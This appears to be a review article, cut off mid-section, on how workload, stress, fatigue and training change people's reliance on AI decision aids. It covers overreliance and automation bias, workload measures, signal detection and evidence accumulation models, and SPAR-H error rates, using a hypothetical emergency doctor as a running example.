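# How training, workload and stress change human decisions made with AI advice, and what this means for explanations

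## Decisions made with AI advice and how their quality is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer or raises an alert, and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, and lenders use them to judge loan applications. These systems are called decision aids, as is the older automation that psychologists studied first, such as cockpit warnings, control-room alarms and drug alerts in hospital software. Having a person make the final decision improves decisions only if that person can catch some of the system's mistakes. How well people catch them depends on what else they have to do, how much time they have, how tired or stressed they are, and what they have learned about the task and the aid.

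*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. Suppose she sees two such patients on one shift, and the system wrongly recommends sending both home. At nine in the morning, with two people waiting, she compares the advice with the electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity), notices a change that does not fit, and keeps the patient in. By six in the evening, fourteen people are waiting and she has not eaten. The second patient's ECG shows the same change, and she has the same medical knowledge, but she finds the recommendation plausible and signs the discharge without checking it against the trace.

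The case is invented but plausible. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* found that prescribers at an English hospital were significantly less likely to override alerts about preventing blood clots when the alerts appeared outside ward rounds, though it covered only 119 alerts in one specialty. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Clinical Decision-Making and Use of Clinical Decision Support When Clinicians are Fatigued* (2025) said that fatigue affects how they use decision support systems.

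### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means following the aid's advice, and researchers measure it by what people do. Trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The doctor may therefore trust the system no more at six than she did at nine, even if she follows its advice more often.

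Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and underreliance is the share of correct advice that a person rejects. Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Automation bias refers to errors that an aid causes. The doctor's evening discharge is an error of commission, since she acted on wrong advice. If she had missed a dangerous drug combination because the system gave no warning, that would have been an error of omission. Commission errors occur in ordinary practice. In one study that *Black Box Warning* describes, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases.

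Complacency means checking an aid less than its known error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the aviation and decision-support studies, links it to competition for attention between tasks. Complacency can go unnoticed for a long time, because a person who never checks makes no visible mistake until the aid makes one.

Many aids also offer an explanation, which here means any information about why the AI gave its advice, such as the features it used, a rule or a written rationale. Explanations are meant to help with verification, which means checking the advice against the evidence before accepting it. They may do so, or they may only make the advice look better founded than it is, which increases overreliance.

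### Conditions that are easy to confuse

The doctor's evening differs from her morning in several ways at once, so researchers who only compared the two could not tell which differences mattered. Task load is the amount of work she is given, in this case fourteen waiting patients. Workload is the mental demand she experiences in dealing with them, which might be much lower for a colleague with twenty years in the job. Time pressure is having less time than a decision needs, or feeling that one does, and it can occur with a single patient. Stress is her response to demands that she judges threatening or beyond her resources. Fatigue comes from long work or lost sleep and can occur without high workload, as on a night shift with no patients.

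Researchers define stress and workload in different ways. According to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, the international standard on mental workload, ISO 10075-1, uses "mental stress" for every outside influence on a person's mind, good or bad, and "mental strain" for the effect on the person. An ergonomist who follows the standard and a psychologist who uses "stress" to mean a threat response can therefore both report an effect of stress but mean different things. Workload has no agreed definition either, according to Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) in *Human Mental Workload*, although most classic definitions compare the demands of a task with a person's limited capacity to meet them.

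Researchers who work from hospital records rarely have a measure of what clinicians experienced, so they count work instead. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians in New York responded to more than a million reminders. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year had no detectable relation to how many reminders the clinician accepted, but the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. A yearly total is evidently a poor guide to what a clinician faces at the moment of decision. A study of emergency physicians also started from a count. As TechTarget reported, the researchers defined workload as the number of days a physician had worked in the past week and trained a model to recognise the notes of physicians with a high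 count. They then treated the model's score as a measure of fatigue. According to the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, that score tracked the quality of decisions about heart-attack testing better than the count of recent shifts did. The score may well pick up fatigue, but the description shifted from task load to workload to fatigue without a separate measure of any of them.

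Training and professional experience are also distinct. Training is instruction, which an experimenter can assign at random. Experience accumulates over years of work, so researchers usually can't assign it and often measure it with a questionnaire. Years of practice are a poor guide to familiarity with a particular aid, since a senior radiologist may never have seen the kind of scan on which a new system fails. Most experiments on AI advice study people with neither training nor experience; the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

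### Measuring workload

The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). After a task, the person rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the original version, the person also compares the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and these answers determine how much each rating counts toward the total. Many researchers now skip this step and take the plain average, since the two totals are often highly correlated.

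A total of this kind does not separate the conditions above well. Temporal demand is close to time pressure and frustration is close to stress, but the total combines them, so a doctor hurrying through easy cases can get the same score as one taking their time over a hard case. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) reports the same criticism, that a summed score may obscure the individual factors. Reporting the six ratings separately is a sensible remedy. Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* collected 19 articles that used a computer simulation of several cockpit tasks at once. The mean score was 25.3 for the low-load versions and 62.8 for the hard ones, but the low-load means ran as high as 56 and the hard ones as low as 45, so a score of 50 could come from either.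 Because people fill in the questionnaire afterwards, they give one summary of a period in which the load may have risen and fallen many times.

A secondary task measures workload closer to the moment it occurs. The participant does something else during the main task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and the experimenter takes slow or missed presses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. However, responding to the tones adds to the workload. Participants may also protect their score on the tones at the expense of the decisions, or the reverse, and an experimenter who doesn't look at both may mistake a shift in priorities for a change in workload.

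Pupil size and heart rate can be recorded continuously and need no answer from the participant. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and their width does not rise steadily with difficulty. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. Players of the hardest version may have partly given up, in which case a small pupil could mean either that the task was easy or that the participant had given up. Researchers also measure the variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually correlates only weakly with NASA-TLX scores, often between 0.10 and 0.30 according to *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*. Even a correlation of 0.30 means that the two share only about 9% of their variance. Heart rate itself rises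 with both mental effort and fear, so a fast heart rate does not show which of them a participant is experiencing.

The measures fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use several together, but Longo and colleagues found that researchers seldom combine self-report, task performance and physiology. Asking separate questions about stress and fatigue is an easy way to start. *Beyond visual comfort*, a study of office lighting, used the NASA-TLX for workload, a stress rating after every task and a fatigue rating after every block of tasks.

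### What accuracy is made of

None of these instruments shows whether the decisions were any good. For a decision with two possible answers, simple accounting does. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and o the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. Then o is overreliance, 1 − c is underreliance, and

accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)·(1 − o).

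The first term counts correct advice that the person followed, and the second counts wrong advice that the person rejected. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. With more than two, the person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, so the second term shrinks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum in slightly different notation.

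The table applies it to three users. Their values of c and o are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| User | c | o | Accuracy if p = 0.80 | Accuracy if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.95 | 0.40 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Loaded | 0.98 | 0.75 | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| Made too suspicious | 0.80 | 0.30 | 78.0% | 79.5% |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the rested user's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%. The loaded user follows nearly all the advice, and her accuracy is 83.4%. That drop of less than five points looks mild, but she accepts three quarters of the wrong advice, compared with two fifths for the rested user. The third user, who may have been sternly warned about AI errors, catches more of them than the other two but scores only 78%, below the 80% he would have reached by leaving every decision to the AI.

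The suspicious user does worse because correct advice is much more common than wrong advice. A person improves on the AI only when they catch more errors than they reject correct recommendations. At 80% accuracy, there are four correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the person has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject correct advice. The suspicious user rejects 70% of wrong advice and 20% of correct advice, a ratio of only 3.5. At 95% accuracy, the required ratio is nineteen, and none of the three users reaches it. At that level, the loaded user is more accurate than the rested one, although her checking is as poor as before. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy with a very good AI would conclude that load had helped.

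Low accuracy can come from following too much or too little advice, or from failing to tell which advice to follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these losses by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. The formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues allow a rougher version of this comparison. The suspicious user follows 70% of all the advice from the 80% accurate AI. Someone who followed that much advice would score 90% by choosing perfectly which advice to follow and 62% by choosing blindly. His actual accuracy is between these, so he has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Urging him to follow more advice would help a little, but he would gain more from getting better at telling which advice is good.

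### Better than either alone

Decision-making with AI advice is usually considered successful if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. Doing better than the unaided person is the easier part, and measuring only that overstates the AI's benefit. In a lung-cancer study cited in In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%. A pair that reached 70% would improve on the radiologist's accuracy but do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that combinations on average did worse than the better of the two alone. The analysis drew on 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the three researchers work.

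An experiment on workload has to test people without the AI under the same load, because load changes the doctor's unaided accuracy but not the AI's accuracy on a given set of cases. If the doctor alone would be right in 75% of cases in the morning, when she is rested, and 60% in the evening, when she is busy (again invented figures), then working with the AI raises her accuracy by 13 percentage points in the morning, to 88%, and by 23.4 points in the evening, to 83.4%. The gain is larger in the evening even though she overrelies on the AI far more then.

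It also has to report c and o separately, because interventions often change both. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate lowered overreliance but raised underreliance compared with one that simply recommended an answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which measures that forced people to think harder reduced their reliance on both wrong and correct advice. Hospital records seldom make this separation possible. Ancker and colleagues knew which of more than a million reminders clinicians accepted. Some of the rejections were surely right, but the researchers could not judge which reminders should have been accepted.

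Even when experimenters know the right answers, their published figures may not be comparable. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In such a design, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. It excludes cases where the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. The definition used here counts those cases as overreliance because the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The doctor at six in the evening never formed a first answer, so only the broader count is possible for her.

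Participants also see few wrong recommendations. In a session of 30 cases with an 80% accurate aid, only six recommendations are wrong, so following rather than rejecting one of them changes a participant's o by 17 percentage points. Experimenters can pool data from many participants or plant more errors than a real aid would make, but people may notice the extra errors and become warier than they would be at work.

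## Models of how demand, stress and skill affect performance

The doctor caught a wrong AI recommendation at nine in the morning but followed the same recommendation at six in the evening, for a patient whose ECG showed the same change. Psychologists have several explanations for a lapse like this. She may have been too aroused to think well, saving effort, or doing two things that draw on the same mental capacity. She may also have seen less in the trace than usual, or settled for less evidence before deciding. The remedy depends on the cause. If she skipped the check to save effort, a shorter explanation of the AI's advice might get her to check again. If she could no longer read the trace properly, she needed a break or a colleague's help.

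### Arousal and the inverted U

In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, and gave them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the lighting made the choice difficult, they learned fastest with moderate shocks. Later psychologists treated the shock as a source of arousal, meaning general alertness and bodily activation, and called the finding the Yerkes-Dodson law.

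The law is best known in a simpler form, an inverted U in which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* criticises the psychologist Donald Hebb's version from the 1950s, which had a single curve and left out task difficulty. Earlier researchers had included difficulty. The primate researcher Harry Harlow, for example, noted that painful stimulation could help a monkey learn to avoid something but stopped it from solving any moderately complex problem. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* (2025) also criticises Hebb's version for this omission, and adds that high arousal did no harm on the easy tasks in the original experiments. In a computer simulation of vision in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*, performance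 was best at high arousal on easy tasks and at medium arousal on difficult ones, which also fits the original version of the law.

The single curve predicts very little about the doctor unless the researcher fixes beforehand where the peak lies and how aroused she is. Otherwise, the researcher can explain worse decisions in the evening by saying she is past the peak, and better ones by saying she hasn't reached it. According to *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* (2026), researchers broadly agree that people perform best at some intermediate level of arousal, but still debate the exact shape of the curve. *Anxiety and Performance in Sex, Sport, and Stage* reports the further criticism that psychologists have applied the law to too many kinds of situation and performance.

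The original version, which includes difficulty, predicts that strong arousal would impair checking a recommendation against an ECG, which is hard, but not accepting it, which is easy. She should therefore follow correct advice as reliably as ever and wrong advice more often. But this prediction extrapolates a long way from a result about mice learning under punishment, and it would need support from experiments on people making decisions.

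### How people protect the main task

Peter Hancock and Joel Warm proposed a different shape in 1989. In their model, people adapt to a task's demands, so performance stays roughly level over a wide middle range and drops steeply at both ends. As demand moves away from the middle, people first feel discomfort but still perform well. Further out, they run short of attention and their performance falls. At the extremes, the body can no longer regulate itself, as in heatstroke. Having too little to do counts as stress, as does having too much, and the task itself is a main source of stress, alongside outside conditions like noise or heat.

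For someone using an aid, this means that ratings of workload and discomfort should rise before decisions get worse. The decline should then be sudden. The doctor might decide as well with ten patients waiting as with two, but much worse with fourteen. Researchers who compared only two and eight would find no effect of load and might wrongly conclude that load is harmless. A radiologist whose aid is nearly always right faces the opposite risk, because monitoring it leaves her with too little to do. Like the inverted U, the model does not predict the levels of demand at which a given person's performance will start to fall. But it does make the testable prediction that discomfort comes first, so finding that performance collapsed in people who felt perfectly comfortable would be evidence against it.

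Robert Hockey's 1997 compensatory control model describes how people try to keep their performance steady. They compare their progress with a goal and correct small shortfalls almost automatically. When a task demands more effort than they had planned, they can try harder, which protects their performance but causes strain and later tiredness. They can also lower the goal by working more slowly or accepting less certainty. Under pressure, people usually protect what they regard as the main task, so Hockey expected most of the damage to appear elsewhere. He expected people to do worse on secondary tasks, switch to simpler strategies, show physical signs of strain, and avoid effort for a while afterwards.

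Verification is likely to slip. In the evening the doctor's main goal is to reach a decision about each of fourteen people, and the AI lets her do that without studying the ECG trace. The model also predicts that overreliance may stay high in the quiet hour after the rush, when load is low but she is still avoiding effort. If her supervisor made checking part of the main task, for instance by asking her to record what she saw on the ECG, she should keep it up better, though some other part of her work would then suffer.

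This account is more useful than the inverted U because it directs researchers to what people stop doing. Like the inverted U, however, it is hard to refute, because it can explain either result. If performance holds under load, people must have compensated, and if it falls, they must have run out of effort or lowered their goals. Researchers can tell whether people compensated only by measuring the side effects separately, for example with a secondary task or a record of what people looked at.

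### Which tasks compete

Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory in the 1980s to explain differences that effort does not, such as why a driver can follow a conversation but not a newspaper article. The theory holds that people have several partly separate pools of capacity, and that two tasks interfere when they draw on the same ones. Wickens separated the pools by sense (seeing or hearing), type of material (spatial or verbal), and stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding). He later distinguished focal vision, which people use for reading, from ambient vision, which helps them stay oriented. To predict interference, an analyst rates how much each task demands, adds up the ratings, and adds a penalty for every pool the tasks share.

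Reading an ECG takes focal vision and spatial judgement. A written rationale from the AI is verbal, so it interferes a little less with the spatial judgement, but it also needs focal vision, and the doctor cannot read a paragraph and a trace at once. Marking the suspicious part of the trace would let her take in the explanation and the evidence together. A spoken rationale would leave her eyes free, but it would compete with the patient's description of the pain. A better format can make an explanation easier to take in, but comparing it with the evidence still takes thought that she needs for other tasks.

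The theory also affects how researchers should measure workload. A secondary task with tones draws mostly on hearing and simple responding, so it might show little extra load even when a written explanation is interfering with other reading. A secondary task with words would be more likely to detect that interference. Wickens's pools help predict how badly two tasks will interfere, but Hockey's model is the better guide to which task will suffer, because that depends on the person's priorities.

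### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two things that can go wrong in the decision itself. Suppose that each ECG gives the doctor an impression of abnormality, which can be written as a number. For patients without a heart attack the numbers vary around 0, and for patients with one they vary around a higher value, d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. This distance d′ is her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell the groups apart. She keeps a patient in when the number exceeds a cut-off, k, which is her criterion. Then

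P(keeps in a patient with a heart attack) = Φ(d′ − k)

P(keeps in a patient without one) = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d′ is 2 and she puts the criterion halfway, at 1, she is right about 84% of patients in each group.

Halfway is the best place only when both conditions are equally likely and both mistakes equally bad. More generally, she makes the fewest mistakes with

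k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds against a heart attack before she looks at the ECG. Now let an AI that is right 80% of the time recommend discharge. If half of such patients have heart attacks, an unrealistic figure that keeps the sum simple, the odds against one are now four to one. The best criterion moves from 1 to 1.69, so she needs a more abnormal trace before she overrules the AI. A recommendation to keep the patient in moves the criterion equally far the other way. A bare recommendation thus changes how much evidence she demands but not how well she reads the trace. An explanation could improve her reading, for example by pointing out a change she would have missed. If it only makes the recommendation more persuasive, it moves the criterion further.

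Load can affect either quantity. The table compares two ways the doctor might use the advice if a hard day halved her sensitivity from 2 to 1.

| | d′ | Accuracy alone | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, best criterion | 2 | 84% | 95% | 38% | 89% |
| Evening, best criterion | 1 | 69% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| Evening, criterion moved only as far as in the morning | 1 | 69% | 88% | 58% | 79% |

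In the evening the doctor follows 81% of the wrong advice, more than twice the share she followed in the morning, yet she is making the best decisions she can. Her own reading has become so poor that she should rely on the AI more. If she let the advice move her criterion only as far as it had in the morning, she would catch more of the AI's errors but score 79%, slightly worse than the AI alone. A rise in overreliance under load is therefore weak evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher would have to estimate d′ and find that the doctor relied on the AI more than her loss of sensitivity justified.

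A warning about AI errors moves the criterion and could make the evening doctor's decisions worse, whereas practice in reading ECGs raises d′. The calculation assumes that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the same faint traces mislead both, she will follow even more of the wrong advice than the table shows. In a luggage-screening task without an aid, Madhavan and Gonzalez found that shorter viewing times, a form of load, lowered sensitivity but did not detectably move the criterion (*Effects of Sensitivity, Criterion Shifts, and Subjective Confidence*, 2006).

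### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory treats the impression as complete when the person decides, so it cannot directly represent hurry. Evidence accumulation models describe how evidence builds up over time. In the simplest version, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts upward towards the right answer at an average rate v, while random noise moves it up and down. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches an upper threshold, +a, first, and the wrong answer if it reaches a lower threshold, −a, first. Someone in a hurry sets the thresholds closer together, so they need less evidence and noise leads them to the wrong answer more often. Skill, a clear image and full attention all make the drift faster.

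One way to represent wrong advice is as a head start, b, which moves the starting point towards the wrong threshold. With noise of unit size, the probability of an error is

P(error) = (e^(2vb) − e^(−2va)) / (e^(2va) − e^(−2va))

With v = 1, a = 1 and no advice, the formula gives an error rate of 12%. Wrong advice with b = 0.3 raises this to 23%. If the person hurries and a falls to 0.5, decisions without advice are about 70% faster, but the error rate is 27%, and the same wrong advice raises it to 62%. The head start does much more harm when the person hurries because it covers 60% of the distance to the wrong threshold, rather than 30%.

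Advice might also act throughout the decision, by changing how fast evidence builds up. Suppose wrong advice lowers the drift from 1 to 0.6 and correct advice raises it to 1.4. These values produce almost the same error rates as the head start when a person is not in a hurry, but different error rates when the person is hurried.

| Error rate | No advice | Wrong advice as a head start | Wrong advice as slower drift | Correct advice as a head start | Correct advice as faster drift |
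|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (a = 1) | 12% | 23% | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| Hurried (a = 0.5) | 27% | 62% | 35% | 8% | 20% |

If advice gives people a head start towards one answer, they follow most of it when hurried, right or wrong. If advice changes the drift, it has less time to work when people hurry, so they follow more wrong advice and reject more right advice. An experimenter could not tell which to expect from the error rates of unhurried people alone. How much skill protects people also depends on how advice works. Greater skill, modelled as doubling the drift from 1 to 2, brings the hurried error rate without advice back down to 12%. At that skill level, the hurried error rate with wrong advice is 44% if the advice gives a head start and 17% if it reduces the drift by 0.4.

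In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted a model of this family to decisions in a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four students and members of the public watched pairs of aircraft on crossing paths and judged whether they would come too close. Each person made 2,400 judgements over two sessions, half alone and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each judgement and usually took about two. The researchers told them that following wrong advice would cost them much more of their bonus than rejecting correct advice.

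Without the aid, participants were right on 89% of trials. With correct advice they were right on 94%, and with wrong advice on 73%. In the earlier formula, c is 0.94 and o is 0.27, so their overall accuracy with the aid was 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about 92%. That is slightly better than the participants alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). People who gained more from correct advice also lost more from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). Correct advice did not speed people up, but when the advice was wrong, correct answers took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 on matching trials without the aid.

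Strickland and colleagues used a version of the model in which each answer has its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the decision. Advice can speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow the total for the other answer (inhibition). With enough excitation, a person could reach a decision without looking at the aircraft at all, but with inhibition alone they still need evidence from the screen. They found a little excitation and a great deal of inhibition, and the inhibition accounted for most of the gain from correct advice and most of the loss from wrong advice.

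They also tested whether advice gave the recommended answer a head start, and found no support for it. The 62% error rate above is therefore a poor guide to a task like theirs. The columns in which advice changes the drift are a better guide, though the two models are not identical. The experiment had no condition with a tight deadline, so it doesn't show whether hurried people use advice in the same way. If they do, the slower responses are a practical problem because, as the researchers point out, an imperfect aid could slow people down when they have no time to spare.

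Participants in the first study also had good reason to be careful, because the aid was only about as accurate as they were and the bonus penalized blind agreement. A later experiment from the same research group, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. With the less reliable aid, people mostly used the advice as they had in the first study. With the more reliable one, they also treated the advice as direct evidence for the recommended answer, especially if they trusted the aid more. Very accurate aids may therefore lead to a kind of reliance that lets people decide while barely looking at the case.

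Extra work can make people more cautious. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged aircraft with and without an aid. In some blocks, they also had to remember certain call signs and respond differently to those aircraft. With this memory task, people raised their thresholds for the ordinary judgement, and the advice produced less excitation than it did without the task. Strickland and colleagues consider this a sensible adaptation, because someone who agreed quickly with the aid would often have responded before noticing the call sign. The memory task may have protected people from overreliance by making them look more closely at the same aircraft, whereas having fourteen people in the waiting room gives the doctor no such reason to look longer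 at an ECG.

Experiments in other settings support parts of this account. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Correct suggestions generally left the efficiency of their decisions unchanged, and wrong ones slowed them down, much as in the aircraft task. However, the researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, because they judged that these students had not engaged with the task. These students may well have overrelied the most, so the remaining data probably understate how many people simply go along with an aid.

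The source of advice can also affect the threshold. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed people X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, labelled as coming from an AI or from other people. In the first experiment, the 46 participants agreed with both sources equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. In the fitted model, a higher threshold, meaning more caution, explained the delay. The result held in a second experiment where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists. Every image came with advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people were more or less cautious than they would have been without it. The researchers also did not vary time pressure enough to show whether the extra caution persists when people are rushed.

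### Multiplying error rates

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need a probability of human error even for emergencies that no one has observed. In SPAR-H, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, the analyst starts with a base error rate, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by a value for each of eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. The method's handbook, NUREG/CR-6883 (2005), lists the multipliers. For a diagnosis, they include 10 for barely adequate time, 2 for high stress, 10 for low training and 0.5 for high training.

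Applied to a poorly trained doctor who is stressed and has barely enough time, the multipliers come to 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. Multiplying 0.01 by 200 gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the handbook therefore uses a corrected formula, where N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

P(error) = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

This gives 2 / 2.99, or 67%. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99. For a highly trained doctor under the same pressure, M is 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10. Only two factors are unfavourable, so the handbook applies no correction and the probability of an error is 10%. With the correction it would be 9%. Training makes a large difference in this calculation, but the figures are part of the method and do not come from a study of doctors.

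In 2007, Boring and Blackman traced the origins of the multipliers and found that most come from THERP, a method from the early 1980s that relied heavily on expert judgement. A larger problem is that the factors affect one another. Having too little time is stressful, so an analyst who multiplies by 10 for time and again by 2 for stress may count part of the same effect twice. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines such correlations. Multiplication also implies that, before any correction, stress doubles the error rate of novices and experts alike. In Hancock and Warm's model, a person with spare capacity can handle the same stress without performing worse, while someone near their limit performs much worse.

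SPAR-H predates present-day AI advice and has no factor for it. An analyst could treat a wrong recommendation as a misleading display, which falls under ergonomics and multiplies diagnostic errors by 50. That puts the error rate at 50% before counting time pressure or stress, however reliable the aid usually is. The method's treatment of dependence may fit better. This step in the US nuclear regulator's guidance for analysts covers cases where one error makes the next more likely, such as when the same crew acts twice in quick succession. If an error would have probability P on its own, high dependence raises that probability to (1 + P)/2. A doctor with a 10% chance of misreading an ECG would then have a 55% chance of repeating the AI's mistake. The designers meant the rule for successive human errors, so applying it to an AI and a doctor is an analogy that would need testing.

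Even a tested version would need separate error rates for wrong and correct advice, where SPAR-H has a single rate. Workload can raise one and lower the other, which a single multiplier cannot do. In the signal detection example, the hard day raised the doctor's errors on wrong advice from 38% to 81% and lowered her errors on correct advice from 5% to 3%.

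## Heavy workload and competing tasks

When tasks compete for attention, checking the AI's advice is the easiest one to drop. With fourteen patients waiting, the doctor soon hears about most of the things she leaves undone. A patient complains about the wait, a nurse asks again for a prescription, and the phone keeps ringing. If she skips comparing the AI's advice with the ECG, nobody complains, and she may not learn of a mistake until the patient comes back. Skipping the comparison also gives her more time for work that other people are waiting for.

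### The attentional account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey make competition between tasks central to their account of complacency. People who have found an aid reliable look less often at the information behind it, or look without taking it in, which leads to errors of omission and commission. Most of the time the aid is right and the lapse does no harm, so people learn to look even less. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

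Much of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers became poor at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. When supervising the monitor was their only task, they noticed failures well. The volunteers therefore became complacent about a reliable aid only when they had other tasks to do.

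Eye tracking shows the shift in attention more directly. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. Students steered while also monitoring engines with help from an alert system that was right 70% of the time. When steering became harder, they looked at the engine display less. Both tasks need focal vision, so some interference was likely. But a loss of skill, which can justify relying more on an aid, would not by itself explain why people look less at the evidence.

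### Alerts and explanations in a drone-control task

Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) tested how workload affects the use of alerts and explanations. Their 30 participants controlled simulated drones and had several tasks, one of them with help from an AI that raised alerts and offered explanations. The researchers tested three levels of workload, each with the AI-assisted task at high and at low priority. Many of the alerts were false, so participants had good reason to verify them.

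Higher workload made participants perform worse at the AI-assisted task and verify fewer alerts, despite the many false alarms. Only the task's priority, not workload, had a detectable effect on how often they used the explanations.

These results look odd together, because explanations are supposed to help with verification. Perhaps participants kept reading explanations for a task they considered important but stopped comparing them with the evidence. An explanation can show what the AI responded to, but the person still has to look at the scene to tell whether the AI was right. Alternatively, workload may have reduced the use of explanations, but too little for an experiment with 30 people to detect. Either way, designers shouldn't conclude that people are checking the alerts just because they open the explanations.

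The effect of priority fits Hockey's idea that people under pressure protect what they regard as the main task. In the 2024 dissertation *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, based on a case study and two experiments, Alami concluded that high workload and low priority both harm performance and the proper use of explainable AI. Employers who add an AI-assisted task to someone's job as a minor duty should therefore expect that person to use the AI's explanations poorly.

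Heavy load can also make people ignore alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% of them false. If the teams are right about the false alarms, about 760 alerts a day are real, and a team that chose at random which alerts to examine would miss about 510 of them. Ignoring an alert is the opposite error from obeying it unchecked, but both happen when people stop verifying alerts.

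### Falling trust and falling attention

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that workload makes people rely on automation. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map of past bomb sites and enemy territory favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. The students then rated their workload and their trust in each source. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, but workload accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that trust (standardised coefficient −0.23).

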